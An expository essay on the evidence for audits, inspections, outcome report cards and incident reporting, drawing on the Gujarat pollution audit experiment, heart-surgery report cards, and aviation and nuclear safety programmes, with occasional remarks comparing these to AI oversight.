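Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly chose factories in the Indian state of Gujarat whose auditors would work under new rules. They then measured both what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted, in this group and in the factories not chosen. Because the assignment was random, the comparison doesn't depend on parallel trends.

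### Auditors who depend on their clients

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and sends a report to the plant and GPCB.

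The plant chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports high readings may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency can expect more work. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its own auditor. The same conflict of interest would arise if AI developers did so. The court's safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of decertification for false reports, did not solve the problem. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. GPCB trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

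All 473 audit-eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The lottery left 240 of them in the ordinary system and moved 233 to a reformed one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report contained.
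3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### Fewer false reports

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that they might. These are the results for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas:

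| Readings at plants in the ordinary system | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The cluster just below the limit probably arose because auditors invented numbers that would not attract attention. If plants had caused it by cleaning up only as much as the law required, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster.

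Across all pollutants, the rechecks found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85%. The gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance reports. In the reformed system, that rate was 23 points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second). The same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system does not explain the result. There was also some interference between the groups. Auditors who had just had a surprise recheck at an ordinary plant seem to have become more accurate at other ordinary plants. If so, the comparison slightly understates how much the reform improved reporting.

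### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. It included plants that had not filed an audit report, about 30% of the total in each year. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system.

A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. Duflo and colleagues needed such a unit because they could not average milligrams of one pollutant with parts per million of another. They converted each reading as follows, using the average and standard deviation of that pollutant in the rechecks:

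standardised reading = (reading − average) / standard deviation

A fall of 0.21 standard deviations is a different percentage for each pollutant, not a fixed 21%. One of the pollutants is biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use up as they break down waste in water. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, or 22% of the average. Sulphur dioxide averaged 64 parts per million with a standard deviation of 108, so the same fall would be about 23 parts per million, or 35%.

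Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10% level, and air pollutants fell by a statistically insignificant 0.05. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This can happen because a plant that cuts its oxygen demand from 191 to 148, for example, is still at nearly five times the limit.

Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The two groups looked alike up to roughly the 75th percentile of pollution, but at the 95th percentile pollution was more than half a standard deviation lower in the reformed system. No estimate for a single percentile is statistically significant, and a few extremely high readings at plants outside the reform contribute a lot to the average difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the extreme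 readings genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. If the reform works by preventing such extremes, capping could also remove part of the real benefit from the estimate. Without a cap, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, so the reform probably reduced pollution, but by an uncertain amount.

### Four changes at once

The experiment compared plants with all four changes to plants with none, which are only two of the 16 possible combinations. Testing all 16 would have left about 30 plants in each group, too few for a useful estimate.

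Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If the fee rises without rechecks, an auditor earns more for the same invented numbers. Rechecks without random assignment still give auditors a reason to be lenient with plants that might hire them again. Without a regulated fee, randomly assigned auditors may not be paid enough to take the measurements. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from combining the parts.

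The fourth change, paying auditors for accuracy, began only in the second year, which helps a little in separating its effect from that of the other three. Auditors reported higher pollution under the new rules from the start of the first year, so the lottery shows that the first three changes together improved reporting. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, after falling for most of a year. This suggests that the pay made auditors even more honest. But no lottery decided when it began, and the second year also brought a new allocation of auditors. The final survey took place after both years, so it can't show how much accuracy pay contributed to the fall in pollution.

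According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's revised audit scheme of January 2015 includes random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that began assigning auditors across the state that March. 3ie's list of changes doesn't include paying auditors for accuracy. If the state left that out, the experiment is still evidence that reporting improved, but we can't assume that pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, as it did in the experiment.

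### Why extra inspections did less

The same researchers tested a simpler reform at the same time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants and required GPCB to assign the extra inspections at random. The experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment, and inspectors had previously visited them about 1.2 times a year on average. A separate lottery within each audit group decided which plants got the extra inspections, as the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* shows:

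| | Ordinary inspections | Extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 120 plants | 120 plants |
| Reformed audits | 116 plants | 117 plants |
| No audit required | 244 plants | 243 plants |

The 2013 estimate for pollution uses only the 236 audit-eligible plants with ordinary inspections, so that extra inspections can't affect it.

Doubling inspections raised compliance only slightly. Shortly before the final survey, some plants also received a letter reminding them of the pollution limits. Among plants that got no letter, pollution was 0.016 standard deviations lower with extra inspections (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.15). The letters had no significant effect either.

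The evidence that better audits are far more effective than more inspections is weaker than the contrast between 0.21 and 0.016 suggests. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The experiments also covered different sets of plants, since half of those in the inspection experiment were not subject to audits.

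Still, poor targeting is a good explanation for a real difference, and it is the one Duflo and colleagues suspect. Left to itself, GPCB inspects half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten visits. An extra visit at random adds little to the scrutiny of a plant that already gets ten. At an ordinary plant, inspectors may find a violation, but probably one too small for a serious penalty. GPCB did not ignore the extra inspections. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from them, and they treated plants in both groups similarly when inspectors had found the same things.

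Duflo and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing plants to inspect, using a statistical model of how GPCB and the plants respond to each other. In the model's simulations, inspections of plants GPCB chose itself led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random inspections. This ratio depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the small effect of the random inspections was measured directly using the lottery.

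GPCB's judgement was useful, but its information on pollution was poor. In the year before the experiment, its inspectors took no pollution readings at more than half of the 960 plants. The reformed audits gave GPCB readings it had more reason to trust, including some from the dirtiest plants, where it was most likely to act.

### Random inspections in California

Random inspections had better results in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as an inspected one, and was the closest in number of employees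 if there were several candidates.

Random selection matters because many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and injuries often fall after a bad year even without an inspection. Levine (2012) gives a related warning about OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise safe employers. Members have far fewer injuries than average for their industry, but employers must have a below-average injury rate to join, so the difference doesn't show that membership reduces injuries.

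The choice of data was just as important. Employers keep injury logs for OSHA, but inspectors who find gaps in them demand better records, which raises the number of recorded injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates logged by very large factories more than doubled. Levine and his co-authors used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection does not change an employer's reasons for recording claims.

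The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Both results are statistically significant, and the improvement seems to have lasted at least five years. Costs may have fallen more than the number of injuries because inspections mainly prevented the more expensive injuries.

Levine and his co-authors also looked for damage to the employers:

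| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Among the inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence against substantial job losses is therefore quite strong, but the evidence against a drop in sales is much weaker, because the data are consistent with a fall of 8%.

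The study measures how one inspection affects the workplace inspected. Employers in the comparison group knew they might be inspected too, so the estimate leaves out any benefit of that threat. The study also can't show why safety improved. Levine suggests that employers may have fixed what the inspector cited, learned something from the visit, or paid more attention to safety.

Random inspections achieved more in California than in Gujarat, possibly because Cal/OSHA chose workplaces at random only within dangerous industries. Inspections were also probably rarer for a Californian employer than for a Gujarati plant, which may have contributed. Better targeting might have helped in the United States as well. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, which used machine learning to predict where inspections help most, estimates that OSHA could have prevented 66% more injuries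 at inspected workplaces by choosing those with the largest predicted benefit.

### Why honest reports need a threat behind them

A plant's owner who thinks only about money will clean up if

increase in the chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty > cost of cleaning up

Suppose a closure order costs any plant $100,000 and cleaning up costs $15,000. An honest audit raises a very dirty plant's chance of closure from 5% to 30%. Its expected loss from staying dirty rises by $25,000, so it cleans up. For a plant slightly over the limit, the audit raises the chance of closure from 1% to 3%. Its expected loss rises by only $2,000, so it does nothing. If the regulator never closes any plants, even an honest audit adds nothing to either plant's expected loss.

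In the year before the inspection experiment, GPCB issued nearly eight closure orders for every 100 plants. In one case, it ordered a plant to close in January 2009, and the plant installed pollution control equipment 16 days later. GPCB ordered the plant to close again in May and let it reopen in June, after the plant had changed its production process.

But GPCB reserved such treatment mainly for extreme cases. Duflo and colleagues found that when GPCB's own inspections gave a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up less than 10% of its actions, and the rest were letters and citations. Above ten times the limit, they made up more than 70%. The plants that cleaned up were therefore the ones that faced the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly.

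This fits the formula well, but nobody assigned penalties at random. The dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements to make. Auditors advise plants on pollution control, and an auditor who had actually measured the pollution could probably give better advice. The reminder letters are weak evidence that information without a new threat has little effect, because plants had only a short time to respond before the survey. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) also leaves open whether monitoring reduces pollution when it has no financial consequences. It cites research on school programmes that combined monitoring with incentives, where the incentives accounted for much of the effect.

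Plants in the ordinary system already disclosed their pollution to the regulator, GPCB, in reports signed by an outside auditor, so on paper they had both disclosure and verification. The reform gave auditors a reason to report accurately, which let GPCB distinguish a plant at ten times the limit from one just below it. Someone other than a regulator can threaten violators with consequences, as workers apparently did after OSHA's press releases. In Gujarat, however, the audit reports went only to the plant and GPCB, so the threat had to come from GPCB. Under a regulator that never punished anyone, the same reform could have made every auditor honest without making the rivers any cleaner.

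## Report cards for heart surgery

Gujarat's auditors reported false pollution readings, which a recheck could expose. A hospital's death rate can mislead even when it is accurate, because the hospital helps decide which patients it treats. Evidence of this comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. In a bypass, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery.

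New York's health commissioner noticed that death rates varied widely between hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. The state released its first figures for hospitals in 1990 and, after a lawsuit, added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

Both states adjusted the rates for risk, because a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent. In broad terms, analysts use patients' ages and recorded illnesses to predict how many would die with average care, then compare the prediction with the actual number. If 10 deaths were predicted and 12 patients died, the hospital did worse than expected.

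### Fewer deaths after surgery

The early results looked very good. New York's health department reported that risk-adjusted deaths had fallen by more than 40% in five years, according to Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997). In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling on access*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) used data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and found that the share of patients who died within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide between 1987 and 1992. They found no sign that surgeons were turning people away. The share of New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass fell slightly, and elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to have one.

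In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues found that the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994 in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting. Much of New York's improvement would therefore probably have happened without report cards. New Jersey is better evidence for them. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan compared regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only one to start a reporting programme in those years, and the only one where the risk-adjusted death rate fell significantly.

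All of these figures count deaths only among patients who had the operation.

### How a death rate can fall while more patients die

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why a surgeon might refuse very sick patients even when report cards adjust for patients' risk. She can see how severe a patient's diabetes is, while the state's analysts may know only that he has it. She may also do so few operations that one or two unlucky deaths put her at the bottom of the ranking, which would hurt her more than equally good luck would help. A mediocre surgeon has another reason to prefer easy cases, because his results on them look almost as good as an excellent surgeon's. In one survey Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

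Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients a year who could have a bypass. Of these, 200 are frail in a way that doctors notice but the state's records don't show. With surgery, 2% of the robust patients and 15% of the frail ones die within a year. Without surgery, 25% of the frail patients die. The hospital operates on everyone until the state publishes the hospital's death rate, then refuses the frail patients.

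| | Operations | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths without surgery | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report card | 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% | 0 | 46 |
| After the report card | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 50 | 66 |

The published rate falls by more than half, while 20 more people die. We can write the death rate among all patients as

(share with surgery × their death rate) + (share without surgery × their death rate)

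which comes to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% = 6.6% after the report card. The hospital publishes only the 2%.

Risk adjustment doesn't help here because the records don't distinguish frail patients from robust ones. If the state recorded frailty, its prediction would fall from 46 deaths to 16 along with the actual number, and the hospital's rating would not improve.

Refusing patients isn't always harmful, though. If only 10% of the frail patients died without surgery, total deaths would fall from 46 to 36. To know whether refusing patients does harm, researchers have to find out what happens to the people who don't get the operation.

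### Following everyone with a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues did this with Medicare records of about 1.77 million people aged 65 or over who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare New York and Pennsylvania with all other states.

Dranove and colleagues chose heart attacks because these are emergencies. If a surgeon refuses to do a bypass, the patient stays in the study, and her death still counts if she dies at home six months later. The design assumes that report cards don't change who goes to hospital with a heart attack. They tested whether the rate of such admissions changed in the two states, and found almost no effect.

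They measured how sick patients were by their hospital costs in the year *before* the heart attack or operation. Surgeons can't alter this figure by recording more illnesses on admission. It is a crude measure, however, because some 70% of heart-attack patients had no such costs, and some of them must have been very ill. These are the changes in average earlier costs between 1990 and 1994:

| State | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
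|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All states except New York and Pennsylvania | +0.1% | +9.4% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier people. In the full model, the estimated shift is 4% to 5% relative to other states.

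Report cards also seem to have improved how patients were matched to hospitals. Heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how sick they were, and teaching hospitals received sicker patients than before. This could save lives if the sickest patients benefit most from a good hospital, although teaching status is only a rough guide to quality.

The next table divides heart-attack patients by whether they had been in hospital during the previous year. It shows the estimated effect of report cards on treatment and outcomes within a year of the heart attack, in cases per 100 patients. In angioplasty, an alternative to a bypass, a doctor opens the blocked artery from the inside with a small balloon.

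| | No earlier hospital stay | Earlier hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.4 | +0.4 |

All the additional bypasses went to the healthier group, which gained little from them. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and came back with heart failure much more often. The estimates for deaths are too imprecise to be useful here. When Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's report cards had no effect until 1993, after the state named surgeons, they estimated a statistically significant increase of 0.8 deaths per 100 patients in the sicker group.

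The drop in angioplasties is too small to explain the whole rise in heart failure. Sicker patients had about 1.5 fewer angioplasties per 100, so even if every patient who missed one had returned with heart failure, the increase would have been 1.5 per 100, not 2.1. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays in treatment and other changes in care explain the rest, and they did find that fewer patients had a procedure within a day of admission. The numbers are easier to reconcile when only the three neighbouring states are used for comparison, since sicker patients then had about three fewer procedures per 100 and heart failure rose by 1.5.

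Only two states adopted these report cards, so another change in their hospitals could have affected the results. But that change would have had to begin at about the same time as the report cards and harm mainly the sicker patients. Report cards probably made surgeons more selective, but it is somewhat less certain that this selectivity caused all of the harm.

### Two answers from the same records

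Dranove and colleagues then applied their model to bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. These are the estimated effects on deaths within a year:

| Patients counted | Change in deaths per 100 patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Those who had a bypass | −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.6 |
| Everyone with a heart attack | +0.45 | −0.2 to +1.1 |

Dranove and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement in the first row to the healthier mix of patients. A researcher who saw only that row would conclude that report cards saved lives.

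Surgeons may still have improved, despite the result in the second row. Only about 16% of heart-attack patients had a bypass in 1994. If better surgery had prevented 1.2 deaths per 100 operations, deaths among all heart-attack patients would have fallen by only about 0.2 per 100, which the study could easily have missed. The second row also excludes any benefit to the roughly three-quarters of elderly bypass patients who had not had a recent heart attack.

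Still, the contrast supports a general rule that an evaluation of disclosure must count failures in the whole population at risk, including cases that the discloser has moved out of the published measure. The safest way to define this population is by an event that happens before the discloser makes any choice, such as a heart attack. Researchers can then follow everyone in it, provided that somebody records the failures. Likewise, if an AI developer tunes its model to a published benchmark, an evaluation should count failures wherever people use the model, including on tasks the benchmark leaves out.

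### After the first few years

Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run because their data cover at most the first four years of the programmes. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop performing bypass surgery and others might work to improve, which could outweigh the early harm.

There is some evidence that weak surgeons did leave. Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* describes a study of 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002, which found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession. Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, saw no real evidence that patients used the ratings to choose a hospital. Evaluators who looked only at patients' choices could therefore miss any benefit from these departures. To say how many lives the departures saved, we would need to know who treated those surgeons'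 patients instead and how the patients fared.

Reviews of the later research are mildly favourable. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) finds that the effects on patients appear mostly positive, but results vary widely between studies. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds that some outcomes improved modestly, but also that doctors avoided high-risk cases. Combining studies can't resolve the disagreement if many of them leave out the patients doctors avoided.

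### Angioplasty and the patients in shock

New York began publishing death rates after angioplasty in 1992, and other states followed. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare heart-attack patients in three states with public reporting and seven without it. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. Before Massachusetts introduced reporting, its doctors used angioplasty about as often as doctors in the non-reporting states, but afterward they used it relatively less often. Yet the death rate among all heart-attack patients was no higher in the reporting states.

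Doctors may have refused only patients whom the procedure would not have helped. Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012) mentions this possibility and fear of bad ratings. Some patients may have received a bypass instead.

*Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015) found a more worrying pattern in heart-attack patients of all ages. Patients who had an angioplasty had 29% lower odds of death in New York and Massachusetts, which had public reporting, than in six nearby states without it. But among all heart-attack patients, the odds of death were 21% higher in the two reporting states. This resembles the invented hospital, but the study compared states during one period, and their patients and hospitals may have differed for reasons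 unrelated to reporting.

A 2006 policy change in New York provides a better test. The state stopped including heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, in its published angioplasty figures, so doctors could treat them without risking their ratings. McCabe and colleagues compared patients in shock (45,977 by NEJM Journal Watch's count) before and after the change in New York and four other states. According to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), the adjusted likelihood of an angioplasty rose by 28% in New York and 9% in the comparison states. Cardiovascular Business reports that hospital deaths among patients in shock, whether or not they had an angioplasty, also fell more in New York.

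This supports the view that public reporting had led doctors to withhold a useful treatment. But the new rule also gave hospitals a reason to classify borderline patients as in shock, since their deaths would then not count. These patients would be less ill than other patients in shock, so including them could lower the group's death rate even if nobody received better care. Researchers could check for this by counting deaths among all heart-attack patients, because reclassifying patients would not change that total.

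Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. This would make it harder for hospitals to improve their ratings by refusing difficult operations, but they would still have to find a way to save more patients. California and Wisconsin had report cards of this kind, and readmissions for heart failure fell there by 0.6 per 100 heart-attack patients relative to states without report cards. There was no robust sign that surgery had shifted towards healthier people, but this was a side result from two states. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care*, a later study in Japan, compared 135 hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 similar hospitals that did not. Deaths among heart-attack patients changed by about the same amount in both groups, although the estimate is too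 imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

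## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars

Advocates of incident reporting for AI often take aviation and nuclear power as their models. In the United States, both industries became much safer over the decades as their reporting systems grew. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they are AI systems and their makers already have to report crashes. But most accounts of reporting in these industries describe a trend, and we can't work out from a trend how many accidents would have happened without the reporting.

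Reporting systems also have a measurement problem, since a near miss in the air may leave no record unless a pilot reports it. The heart surgery studies mostly avoided this because Medicare's records show whether a patient has died, regardless of what the hospital publishes.

### How a successful scheme can raise the count

The number of failures on record depends partly on the detection probability:

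recorded failures = true failures × detection probability

Suppose an industry adopts a reporting scheme that prevents a fifth of its failures and also makes people more willing to report the rest.

| | True failures | Detection probability | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| After the scheme | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The industry has become safer, but its record has become a third worse.

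Researchers rarely know the detection probability, but they may be able to say how much it could have changed. Written as factors, the relationship is

change in true failures = change in recorded failures / change in detection probability

In the example, recorded failures rose by a factor of 40/30, or 1.33. Suppose we know only that detection improved by a factor between 1 (no improvement) and 2. True failures then changed by a factor between 1.33/2 = 0.67 and 1.33/1 = 1.33. They may have fallen or risen by up to a third, and more years of the same records won't show which. To show that failures fell, a researcher would need evidence that detection improved by a factor of more than 1.33.

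A second list of failures can provide such evidence. If the police know of 50 serious crashes involving a company's cars and the company reported 40 of them, the company's detection probability is about 80%. That figure is too high if the crashes that police hear about are also the ones a company is most likely to notice. Researchers can instead count only failures that nobody can overlook, such as fatal airline crashes. But these are so rare that a study may have too little statistical power, as Ho and colleagues found with hospital admissions for food poisoning.

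### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly done the same thing in the same place. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. NASA runs it, because pilots are reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. It works as follows:

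1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a description of an event.
2. Analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds anonymous reports to a public database.

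The pilot needs the receipt if the FAA later learns from another source that she broke a rule. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no other violation in the past five years. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

Since the 1990s, many airlines have also run an Aviation Safety Action Program for their own staff. The airline, the FAA and usually the union each have a member on a committee that reads the reports and agrees on a remedy, such as retraining a pilot or rewriting a checklist. The FAA doesn't punish people whose reports the committee accepts, but the committee rejects reports of deliberate recklessness, drug use or alcohol use. The committee's members know which airline and route a report concerns, so they can act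 on details that NASA has to remove.

Flight-data monitoring detects problems whether or not anyone is willing to report them. Recorders on an aircraft log its speed, altitude and many other quantities, and software searches each flight for deviations, such as an approach that was too fast. Airlines normally keep the pilots' names from managers and let a trusted gatekeeper, often from the union, ask the crew what happened. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts.

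These systems differ in how well they measure safety. If ASRS reports double, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more candid. An airline that monitors every flight can calculate the number of fast approaches per 1,000 flights, and that number doesn't depend on how candid pilots are. But flight recorders won't show that a pilot misheard an instruction if the controller corrected her before she acted on it.

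### Other reasons flying became safer

It is tempting to credit reporting with the fall in airline accidents since the 1970s. But American airlines made many other changes in the same decades:

| Change | When | Accidents it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warnings | mid-1970s | flying into terrain |
| Training in how crews share work and challenge each other's mistakes | from about 1980 | errors that a colleague notices but doesn't correct |
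| Collision-avoidance systems | by the end of 1993 | mid-air collisions |
| Wind-shear warnings | 1990s | sudden loss of lift near the ground |
| Stricter rules for commuter airlines | late 1990s | crashes of small airliners |
| Terrain warnings that use digital maps | by 2005 | flying into terrain |

Ground-proximity warnings are designed to prevent the type of accident that killed the people on the TWA flight, and airlines installed them at about the time ASRS began. So we can't tell from the accident rate alone which of the two prevented more crashes.

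Adjusting for the new equipment wouldn't solve the problem either. Pilots' reports may have helped persuade regulators to require some of it, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the benefit of reporting. ASRS also has no obvious comparison group, because it has been open to all American pilots from the start and its warnings reach people who never file a report. Airlines adopted their own programmes at different times, which makes a comparison possible in principle. But adoption was voluntary, and the airlines that adopted early may have had managers who cared more about safety.

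### Near misses that airlines ignored

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether airlines learn from near misses. It covered 64 commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study*. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines. After near misses, they improved only when the event had shown obvious signs of danger.

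Many warnings from the remaining near misses go unused. The Enterprise cites research finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, almost all of which land safely. Managers may take a safe landing as proof that their procedures work, even if a wetter runway would have led to an accident. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that apparently benign ones may still be "slipping through the cracks".

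This is better evidence than a national trend because it relates each airline's safety to what that airline and its competitors had experienced. Better aircraft across the industry would not easily explain why some near misses preceded an improvement and others did not. But nobody assigned accidents or near misses at random, so some of the improvement after accidents could be a return to normal after a bad year. This return to normal could also explain some of the contrast between near misses, if the frightening ones are more common in bad years.

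Madsen and colleagues estimated how safety changes after an event, so their study doesn't show what a reporting programme adds. Pilots at American airlines could report to ASRS throughout the period, so every American airline in the study already had access to near-miss reports. If the result is right, an airline with these reports still had to recognise the danger in an event that had ended well, and then change something, to become safer.

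### Peer review at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check that members met them. All the companies joined.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant, watching operators at work, inspecting equipment and questioning staff. The team then presents its findings to the company's senior executives, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the reports or the grades, so that staff will speak openly. But the companies' chief executives, who meet every year, know one another's grades.

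Poor grades also cost money. Plant owners insure their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Owners have another reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

INPO has had less power on its own than this suggests. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its problems continued. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the power company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The case suggests that peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it up, much as honest audits in Gujarat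 seem to have needed the threat of closure.

### An industry in which every plant joined

The average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year around 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO's defenders would expect this improvement, but other changes may also have contributed to it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also demanded better training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans, and operators were gaining experience.

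To separate INPO's contribution from these changes, we would need American plants that had the same regulator and experience but did not belong to INPO. There were none, so the positivity assumption fails, and larger samples or better statistical controls would not help.

Foreign plants are a poor comparison because they had other regulators and often other types of reactor, and most of their operators joined a similar international association in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. The years before INPO are not much better, because the accident that led the companies to found it also led to new regulations. Researchers could use the timing of INPO's visits to study whether plants improve afterward, but that would measure the effect of an additional visit. This effect may be small even if membership has a large effect, since managers prepare for visits all the time.

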